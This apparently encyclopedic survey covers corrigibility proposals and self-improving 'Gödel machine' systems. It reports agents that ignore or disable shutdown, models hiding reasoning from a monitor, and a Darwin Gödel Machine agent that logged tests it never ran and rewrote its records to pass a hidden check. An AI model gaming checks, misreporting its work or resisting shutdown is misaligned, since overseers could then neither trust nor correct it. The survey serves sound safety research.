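Here a₁ is the action the agent takes before it learns whether somebody has pressed the button. The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal work, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so it will not give up any of its ordinary utility to change the chance of a press. After a press, the agent can no longer affect f, so it maximizes U_S by shutting down.

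Unfortunately, the compensation also covers damage to the shutdown mechanism. For example, the agent may be able to build either a successor that obeys the shutdown button or a slightly more productive one that ignores it.

| | Successor that obeys | Successor that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 89 | 1,100 |
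| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The function U_S heavily penalizes a successor that keeps running, but f cancels the penalty exactly. The disobedient successor is worth 100 in either case and the obedient one is worth 99, so the agent builds the disobedient one. This is why the agent in the building-site example would give up nothing to make its machinery obey a shutdown command.

Designers could use the same method to repair a utility function. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch that changes an AI from one utility function to another. Pressing the switch could make the dust robot start working for clean floors. The robot would not have to prove that clean floors bring in more dust, because its initial function would already specify what to value after the switch. But a Gödel machine could still save processing time by deleting the code that checks the switch.

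Utility indifference also makes an agent act as though nobody will ever press the button, which can lead to strange plans. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 units on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only outcome without a press is heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10, even though the arm doesn't make heads any more likely.

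Soares and colleagues think that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might prevent such plans. They consider the problem with successors harder to solve, because the compensation that causes it is central to utility indifference. Armstrong's own version does preserve the shutdown mechanism, but it makes the agent act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximizing agent and proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes. The agent even gains an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which the 2015 design lacked. However, a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. The layer's designer must also correctly determine who has the authority to use it, because the agent would protect a mistake about this too.

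### Christiano's basin of attraction

The off-switch game and utility indifference both require designers to get part of the function exactly right. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects much less precision to be enough. His post *Corrigibility* (2017) describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference for being able to correct it. When she presses the off button, the agent turns off because she wants it to, not because it has new evidence or carefully balanced incentives.

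Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, which would preserve any mistakes in those preferences. Christiano's agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better, so it helps her improve it. Many imperfect agents would therefore develop in the same direction, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction". Designers would then only have to get "close enough", because a small mistake wouldn't lead to failure.

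The Gödel machine shows a limit to this argument. An agent that improves itself by its present standard can correct only what is a flaw by that standard. For example, a cleaning robot might maximize its owner's approval, which its designers defined as her pressing a button within an hour of the cleaning. If the robot starts with a wrong idea of when she wants the kitchen cleaned, it corrects the mistake because doing so gets more approval. But proper cleaning gets approval 90 times in 100, and pushing the dirt under the carpet gets it 98 times. The designers intended a utility function based on what she thinks a week later. A robot with that function would clean properly and get eight fewer button presses per 100 cleanings, so a proof gate that uses the present definition rejects the repair.

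Christiano replies to this example with a version of his proposal in which the agent predicts how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" The robot's owner would object to the dirt under the carpet, so it would count as a flaw by this standard. Christiano argues that an agent needs only a rough model of people to know that they don't want to be misled, and that more capable agents will make this prediction more reliably.

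This reply greatly widens the range of flaws the agent can correct, to include anything the overseer would object to if she understood it. But it does not cover flaws in the part of the agent that identifies the overseer and interprets her answers. If that part treats whoever holds the remote control as the overseer, a thief can redirect the robot, and the owner's complaints will not count as corrections. The remaining disagreement is whether designers can get this smaller part right on the first attempt.

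Christiano grants that some small changes would push an agent out of the basin, and that an agent that learns to be corrigible may fail in unfamiliar situations. He also reports Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave differently when it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons rather than to be a principle it examines.

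Requiring a proof before each rewrite could help keep a corrigible agent corrigible. If the axioms are sound, this requirement would block rewrites that accidentally made the agent less willing to accept correction.

Researchers have not settled whether training an AI to accept correction would make its corrigibility stable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts Christiano's argument with the possibility that training produces AI systems that protect their existing goals, and finds no current result that decides between the two. It considers his mechanism plausible, since training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could have this effect. It is unclear whether the effect would carry over to situations unlike those in training.

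### Formal proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate scores, called utility heads. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the ordinary task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh safety.

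For example, the weights could be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, with task scores between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores +1 on the first head and acting without it scores −1, so waiting gains 20 units. Acting without approval could gain the agent at most 12 units on truthfulness, 5 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, a total of 19, so the agent waits.

Nayebi's agent has a better reason to ask than the robot with two candidate functions, because it gains utility from waiting even when it is sure what the person will say. The robot asked only because the answer was useful, and stopped once it was certain. The person therefore has to respond to Nayebi's agent every time, and the proof that the agent benefits people assumes that she always stops actions that are worse than shutting down. Nayebi also shows that an agent can satisfy the conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than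 good.

Designers would probably have to train the heads from data, so Nayebi includes a theorem for heads with errors. For a single decision with the weights above, if the errors in the total score and in planning are each at most 0.002, the chance of a violation is at most roughly 3%. But the theorem requires the score error to stay within that limit in every possible history. A head that is accurate on average could still be badly wrong in a rare situation, and the agent might seek out that situation because the error gives it a high score.

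The theorem for agents that make many decisions has a more restrictive condition. Each safety margin must exceed

2W × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and W is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task score. The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than the weight of that head. W is more than four times that weight, because three other heads have larger ones. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, whatever weights the designers choose. A reward two steps away then counts for little more than 1% of an immediate one. An agent that cares so little about the future has little reason to resist shutdown anyway.

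Nayebi hard-wires the five heads and requires every new agent to inherit them "verbatim". This avoids the problem with utility indifference by restricting what the agent may build. A Gödel machine under this restriction could no longer rewrite every part of its software, and a mistake in one of the heads would pass unchanged to every successor. If an attacker overwrites the heads, no general procedure can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this with an agent that causes harm if and only if a given program eventually stops, which no procedure can determine for all programs. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

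Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts updates. The agent first gets a free option to refuse an update, so it has no reason to pay for another way to prevent one. Hudson then rewards the agent for each action as though it were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus, δ, if it accepts:

reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ, if the agent accepts updates

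reward = Q(action, refusing updates), if it refuses

Q is the predicted value of the action under the original goal. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target or make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Going straight is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down on the way, and the detour is worth 9. With δ = 0.1, going straight and accepting shutdown earns 10.1, more than any other choice. The agent considers only its immediate reward, so its choice is not affected by the fact that an update will prevent it from reaching the target.

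The construction requires a "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on what the agent's own goal is. It also requires accurate predictions of value, and designers must specify which channels may carry updates. Hudson warns that the transformation does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so loses it no utility, so designers must ensure that every way of blocking them loses it at least a little. This would be hard to ensure for a machine that can delete the code that receives updates. Hudson extends the construction to newly created agents, but the extension's basic definitions take as given which actions would create agents that are not corrigible.

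In Hudson's experiments with simple grid worlds, agents trained by standard methods resisted updates, while agents with the transformed goals accepted them. Prompts based on the idea also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. These results suggest that the method can change behaviour in practice, although a prompt does not give a language model the utility function in the theorem.

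The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that compares only histories of the same length, so it has no preference between a shorter life and a longer one. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown, and it does not need to be uncertain about its goal. Hudson objects that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were guaranteed, and that the approach can reduce performance.

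Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent never to cause anyone to press its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this condition, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. The paper also requires obedience only in specified circumstances, so designers would have to describe those circumstances correctly.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer goes further and makes shutdown the agent's main goal. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that a weak agent cannot shut itself down and does useful work instead, while one strong enough to defeat its containment switches itself off. The scheme works only if developers then stop building stronger systems, which no engineer can guarantee. *The Law of Stop* therefore recommends permissions and external controls that do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

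## From proofs to tests: the Darwin and Statistical Gödel Machines

A control that works without the machine's cooperation must be something the machine cannot rewrite, and Schmidhuber's design lets the machine rewrite almost everything except its hardware. Since 2025, researchers have built several self-improving systems that are named after the Gödel machine but cannot rewrite the process that judges their changes. These systems also replace the proof with a test that runs the new version and measures how well it performs. A test can reveal improvements that nobody can prove. But people choose what the test measures, and the machine cannot change that choice, even on the terms Schmidhuber allowed.

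### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system help. For example, a test-running tool ought to help a program that writes software, but one designed for a different set-up may confuse it. Their system makes the change first and then measures the result.

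The first agent consists of a large language model and some code that lets the model run commands and view or overwrite files. The agent's own code is software like any other, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. Each round has four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, and having many children makes it less likely.
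2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
3. The system tests the child on a set of programming tasks.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it.

An agent's score affects how often it becomes a parent, not whether it enters the archive, so a child that scores lower than its parent can still have descendants. In the main run, the lineage of the best agent included two such children, which a rule requiring a higher score at every step would have rejected.

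The archive also makes mistakes easy to undo. A bad child does not overwrite its parent, and the system can return to any earlier agent, much as Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm could restore old values. Under the rule in step 4, the Darwin Gödel Machine never builds on a child that has lost the ability to edit code. The original Gödel machine has no such rule and may delete its own proof searcher if that brings more utility.

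An agent can change its prompts, its tools and the order in which it works, but not the language model, whose parameters stay frozen. It also cannot change the benchmark (the tasks and their scoring) or the procedure that manages the archive and picks parents. Zhang and colleagues hope to let later versions retrain the model and rewrite the selection procedure, but say they have not done so yet because of limited computing power. They also suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary.

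### From 20% to 50%

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software-project problems that people had filtered to remove unsolvable ones. Testing every agent on every task would have been too expensive, so each agent first attempted 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 and ranked among the top two went on to another 140.

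After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The system had developed tools for viewing particular lines of a file and replacing part of it, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. It had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best.

Picking the highest of many scores favours lucky agents, but luck typically moves a score on 200 tasks by only three or four percentage points, far too little to explain the rise. The system's two main features, self-modification and the archive, both seem to matter. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon levelled off. A version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, also did worse.

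In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026), OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

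The rise from 20% to 50% is still some evidence of improvement, because the first and last agents used the same language model and could both draw on whatever it had memorized. But faulty tests may have favoured agents whose solutions suited the tests over agents whose solutions were correct, so results on other tasks are better evidence. The best agent from the SWE-bench run was developed without Polyglot, a benchmark with exercises in several programming languages, yet it solved 28.9% of that benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

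*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) lists higher scores for later systems on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, with 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine. These systems use different language models, so the scores do not show which method of self-improvement is best. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by how well their descendants have done, which brings it a little closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which counts the effects of all later rewrites.

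### A perfect score without the intended work

The agents sometimes produced false records of their work. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, one of the organizations behind the project, describes an agent that wrote a log showing that its code had passed tests it never ran. The log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent continued as though the tests had succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to correct this fault. They replaced the usual score with one from 0 to 2 that was supposed to measure whether an agent really used its tools, and ran the system for 150 rounds. The agents could not see the scoring code, because in earlier trials they had exploited it more often when they could see it.

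One variant reached 1.67 by reducing the number of false records. Another reached a perfect 2.0, the highest score in the archive, after only two modifications, but it still had the fault. It had disobeyed its instructions by changing how it recorded its work, so the check no longer detected signs of the fault.

The researchers, not the system, noticed the problem. Sakana AI credits the archive, whose traceable record of every change let people read what the variant had done to its code. Reviewing thousands of longer and more complicated changes this way would be much harder.

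The variant altered the material that the check examined, not the check itself, as Ring and Orseau's delusion box alters a signal before it reaches an agent's sensors. Designers who want to prevent a machine from tampering with a measure therefore have to protect the measure's inputs as well as its code.

### A certificate instead of a proof

Even a fair test can approve a bad rewrite by luck, and this becomes more likely as a machine tests more rewrites. If a machine tests 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that limits the total risk of approving a bad rewrite over the machine's whole life.

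They define the utility U(s) of a system s as its average score, between 0 and 1, over a specified source of test cases. A candidate c improves on s if U(c) is greater than U(s). Adopting any other candidate counts as an error, even if its utility equals that of s.

The machine can search for candidates by any method. Once it has chosen one, it freezes the candidate and compares it with the current system on newly drawn test cases. New cases are needed because the candidate may have been chosen for a lucky result on the earlier ones.

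One of their certificates works like a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fixed share of what it has on each test case. If X is the candidate's score minus the present system's score, the money is multiplied by

1 + λX

where λ is the share it stakes. With λ = 0.5, the money grows by half when only the candidate gets the case right, falls by half when only the present system does, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better than the present system, the gate cannot expect to make money. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α units is then at most α. For α = 0.025, the gate needs 40 units, which takes ten wins if there are no losses. It can look at the total at any time without weakening the guarantee.

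The designers choose the total risk they will accept, δ, and the gate divides it among its attempts. One of the schedules that Wu and colleagues suggest is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

for attempt k. If δ = 0.05, the first three attempts get 0.025, about 0.0083 and about 0.0042, and the sum never exceeds 0.05 however long the machine runs. The probability that the machine ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5%. This remains true if the results of earlier tests influence which candidates come later.

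Failed attempts also use up part of the budget, so the gate becomes stricter. By the tenth attempt, it requires 2,200 units, or 19 wins without a loss. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a small but real improvement in one of their simulations would be detected with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. A test at the usual 5% level detected it about 29% of the time, but the gate on its tenth attempt detected it less than 5% of the time.

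If the utility function U stays fixed and the machine makes only certified changes, there is at least a 95% chance that the value of U never falls. It may never rise either, since a machine that rejects every change also satisfies the guarantee. U must stay fixed because a series of changes, each an improvement by a different standard, may not add up to an improvement by any one of them.

Wu and colleagues therefore place the evaluator, test data, certificate code and budget record in a "protected verification layer" that candidates cannot rewrite. Any change to U or this layer needs a separate justification, and a certificate obtained under the old rule does not authorize it. Under Schmidhuber's rule, by contrast, the old utility function authorizes a new one.

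### What the error budget achieved

In one experiment, the machine chose among seven settings for a program that calculates areas under curves. Its utility was the share of 36 problems that the program answered accurately enough. Wu and colleagues ran each method 2,000 times for 40 rounds.

| Method | Runs with at least one bad change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever looks better on eight cases | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
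| Confirm each candidate separately at the 5% level | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Confirm each candidate within the total budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Confirmation prevented bad changes but took about nine times as many comparisons as the quick method. In this experiment, adding the total budget to ordinary confirmation required more testing without any benefit. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers, even the quick method made no mistakes, and all three methods ended with the same score.

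The budget made more difference in simulations with artificial gains and losses. The total budget reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3.35% and 3.95% under separate confirmation to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Almost all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect, not harmful ones. It also made the machine reject many useful changes. In one setting with only small improvements, the machine adopted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run with the budget and 1.30 without it.

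Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on a neural network that classifies images. The machine trained several copies with different learning rates, which control how much each training step adjusts the network, and submitted the best copy for confirmation. In 25,000 comparisons, the candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the present network alone was right 954 times, so the gate adopted the candidate. Accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%.

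The next candidate had looked about 0.4 percentage points better during development. At confirmation, it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate kept the existing network. The experiment shows that the procedure can run in a real training loop, but two decisions are too few to measure how often it makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues no longer count earlier results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and LunarLander, a simulated landing task, as certified improvements, because the statistical bounds in the earlier graphs did not support that claim.

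A gate like this may eventually stop a machine from improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt can use only a fixed number of win-or-lose comparisons, and the gate keeps dividing a single budget across attempts, the machine will almost certainly adopt only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. They don't give a useful estimate of when the changes would stop, and the machine might avoid the problem by gathering more evidence per attempt.

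### The coin machine and the dust robot take a test

Measurement can correct a mistake that a proof gate preserves. The coin machine's axioms allowed only a 0.5 or 0.6 chance of heads, so it did not buy profitable tickets even after 90 heads in 100 tosses. A statistical gate could use the same tosses to calculate what the tickets would have earned.

Each ticket would have gained 0.3 units on heads and lost 0.7 on tails. With λ = 0.5, the gate's money grows by 15% after heads and falls by 35% after tails, so 90 heads and 10 tails turn 1 unit into about 3,900. The threshold for approving the purchases on the gate's first attempt is only 40 units. This method assumes that future tosses will come from the same source, but it does not require a list of possible coins, which could omit the right one.

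Such a gate would not stop the dust robot from adopting the bin trick. In testing, the trick collects 5 grams an hour instead of 1, and the gate soon certifies it as an improvement. A program that keeps the floors clean collects 0.9 grams an hour and fails. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot repair a misspecified objective. The test replaces axioms about the world with evidence, but it takes the utility function as given, as the proof did.

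A certificate also establishes less than a target theorem, because it shows only that a candidate is better than the present version, not that adopting the candidate is better than continuing to search. A candidate that doubled a machine's earnings but deleted its searcher would be certified, even if the searcher was about to find something much better.

### No automatic gate accepts exactly the improvements

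Even if the designers know what they want to measure, they cannot build an automatic gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves this with the contrary program, which runs the gate on a copy of itself and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict wrong.

In the formal version, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The present program outputs 0, and the contrary program outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The contrary program needs access to its own code, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some behaviours score higher than others.

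Even if a gate doesn't have to judge every candidate correctly, it can't always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one. Suppose a list contains one new program followed by endless copies of the present one. The new program outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 otherwise. The gate then either returns a program that is no improvement or misses the only improvement on the list.

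Letting the gate make random choices does not help. If a gate that flips coins were wrong at most a third of the time, a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept whenever that chance is at least half. That program would be a perfect deterministic gate, which cannot exist.

Hiding the gate's code makes a contrary program harder to write, but one still exists. A system that receives feedback can also learn to predict what a hidden gate will accept. The hidden check in the Darwin Gödel Machine was therefore a useful defence but not a guarantee, and one variant got past it.

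A proof gate with sound axioms never accepts a bad change, so its only mistakes are missed improvements. For example, suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and outputs 1 if the search succeeds. A replacement that outputs 1 immediately is an improvement only if the original search never succeeds, so approving it would require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

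A fixed proof system must miss infinitely many such improvements. A computer could list everything the gate will ever accept by working through all possible proofs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add them by hand, and the list would contain every true improvement. The list would then identify every program that never outputs 1, since replacing such a program with one that outputs 1 is an improvement. By running all programs alongside this list, a computer could determine for every program whether it ever outputs 1, which no computer can do.

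Automatic gates can avoid these problems by measuring less. A gate that gives each program a fixed time limit and considers only a fixed number of candidates can run them all, so it will always find an improvement in the timed score if one of them offers it. The contrary program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate, including all its tests, and could not finish within one program's time limit. But the gate now guarantees improvement only in the timed score, which may not be what the designers want.

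### A rising test score and a falling true score

*The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of updates to show how far a program's true score and timed score can differ. Suppose a program has four tasks and the gate allows one minute for each. The true score is the number of tasks the program eventually gets right, and the timed score is the number it gets right within a minute.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Timed score | True score |
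|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | right, slow | right, slow | right, slow | right, slow | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | right, fast | right, slow | right, slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | right, fast | right, fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

The slow answers take just over a minute, so the gate scores them the same as wrong ones. Each update makes one slow answer fast and another wrong. Only the faster answer changes the timed score, so the gate accepts both updates. The timed score rises from 0 to 1 to 2, while the true score falls from 4 to 3 to 2.

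No program in this series refers to the gate or tries to deceive it, and the gate makes no errors by its own standard. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the timed score could prove that both updates were worthwhile, and a statistical gate could certify them with as much confidence as its designers liked. An error budget would not block these updates, because it only limits how often a gate is wrong about its measure.

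A two-minute limit would reveal the problem, because the slow answers would count and the same three programs would score 4, 3 and 2. Designers could use the short test for everyday decisions and occasionally repeat the evaluation with a longer limit. This would catch some losses, though a similar series of programs could exploit the new limit. It is an open question how much the system could lose between long tests if it can learn when they take place.

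Nobody has shown that the Darwin Gödel Machine declined in this way, but its agents work under time limits. The improvement on Polyglot is some evidence against a general decline, since the agent also did better on tasks that were not used in its development.

The theorems don't cover a gate that depends on a person's judgment, because a contrary program has to run the gate to get its result, and it cannot run a person. But someone who saw only the timed scores would still approve both updates. The researchers found the faulty variant in the Darwin Gödel Machine by looking at the variant's code as well as its score.

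### Choosing among many versions

A machine that makes thousands of choices using the same limited evidence can also overfit to chance patterns in that evidence. Wang and colleagues showed that self-improvement can leave a learner unable to learn. They distinguish five kinds of self-modification, in which a learner changes how it learns, which rules it can represent, how information moves through it, what kind of computer it runs on, or how it selects changes.

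Some of these changes are riskier than others. Switching to a faster training method may leave the set of possible rules unchanged, while raising the polynomial degree enlarges it. This is also why their limit on complexity has to cover all the versions the learner could turn itself into, taken together, not just each one separately.

Suppose a learner has to sort ten points into two classes, so there are 1,024 ways to label them. The learner can switch among 1,024 versions of itself, each with one fixed rule that produces a different labelling. No version can adjust to the data, but by choosing the version with the highest score, the learner can match any labels, including wrong ones. The danger comes from the freedom to choose among versions, which is easy to overlook when inspecting only the version in use.

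The Darwin Gödel Machine made limited use of this freedom because its main run produced only 80 agents. A much longer run on the same tasks would give it more opportunity to overfit to them. Darzi and colleagues guard against this by selecting agents on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. With the language model GPT-4o, their agent's average score on 100 programming tasks not used in the search rose from 81.2% to 87.0%.

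The Statistical Gödel Machine draws new cases for every confirmation to guard against choosing a candidate that was merely lucky on earlier ones. In the image experiment, however, it drew them from a fixed collection of about 50,000 images, so its certificates covered accuracy on that collection, not on images in general. The separate set of images gave some reassurance about accuracy beyond the collection, but it was not part of the guarantee.

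### Who can replace the measure

In all these designs, a measure decides which rewrites count as improvements. They differ in who can change that measure.

| Design | Support for a rewrite | Can the machine replace the measure? | Who else can replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | A proof that it raises utility | Yes, if the present measure favours the change | Designers with access to its memory |
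| Darwin Gödel Machine | A benchmark score, which influences later selection | No | The researchers running the system |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | A statistical certificate | No | Designers who can justify the new measure |

A third arrangement keeps the proof but prevents the machine from changing its utility function. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, build a self-improving program from one function that evaluates its code and another that modifies it. In their version of the Gödel machine, the axioms and utility function are read-only data. A dust robot built this way could not install the intended function, even if it were offered extra dust for doing so. Its designers would have to change the data themselves.

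A Darwin Gödel Machine can be easier to correct than a Gödel machine when its measure of success is wrong. The designers of a Gödel machine have to correct it before it can prove that blocking their changes is worthwhile. Researchers who run a Darwin Gödel Machine can stop it, write a better benchmark and retest the whole archive, without having to show that the change improves scores on the old benchmark. The archive still has the code of agents that scored badly before, and some of them may turn out to be the best on the new benchmark.

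The way these systems select agents also gives the agents less reason to resist researchers. The dust robot locked its access panel because it calculated how much dust it would lose if someone edited its utility function. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection procedure gives agents more descendants for solving more programming tasks, without calculating what such an edit would lose. Resisting the researchers would help an agent only if it raised its score on those tasks. A capable language model might still have other reasons to interfere, and freezing its parameters would not remove them.

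A machine that cannot rewrite the measure may still affect the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and strict time limits. This kept the agents away from the host computer, but it did not stop one variant from changing the records that the check examined. Some later designs separate the system further from its evaluation. According to Darzi and colleagues, AIDE² keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation.

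Researchers are also starting to let the measure change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which evaluators develop alongside the agents they judge, within limited periods that keep the standard reasonably stable. Such a system could replace a benchmark that its agents had learned to exploit. But it needs a way to decide whether a new evaluator is better than the old one. If it uses a fixed rule, a mistake in that rule is as hard for the system to correct as one in a fixed benchmark.

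*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example of what people may have to supply from outside. A learner tries to discover a rule by asking a teacher questions, and it can rewrite the program that chooses the questions. A protected check determines when it has asked enough. In one case, the rule assigns 0 or 1 to every number according to its last three binary digits. If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, two rules fit all the answers but give different values for 1. The protected check detects that 6 would add nothing to the answers for 3 and 5, so it makes the learner ask about 1 instead. The three answers then determine the rule for every number.

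The check works because someone has specified which kinds of rule are possible. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out the information the check needs from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. If the true rule depends on a fourth binary digit that the specification omits, the check will mark the task complete too early, however much the learner improves its questions.
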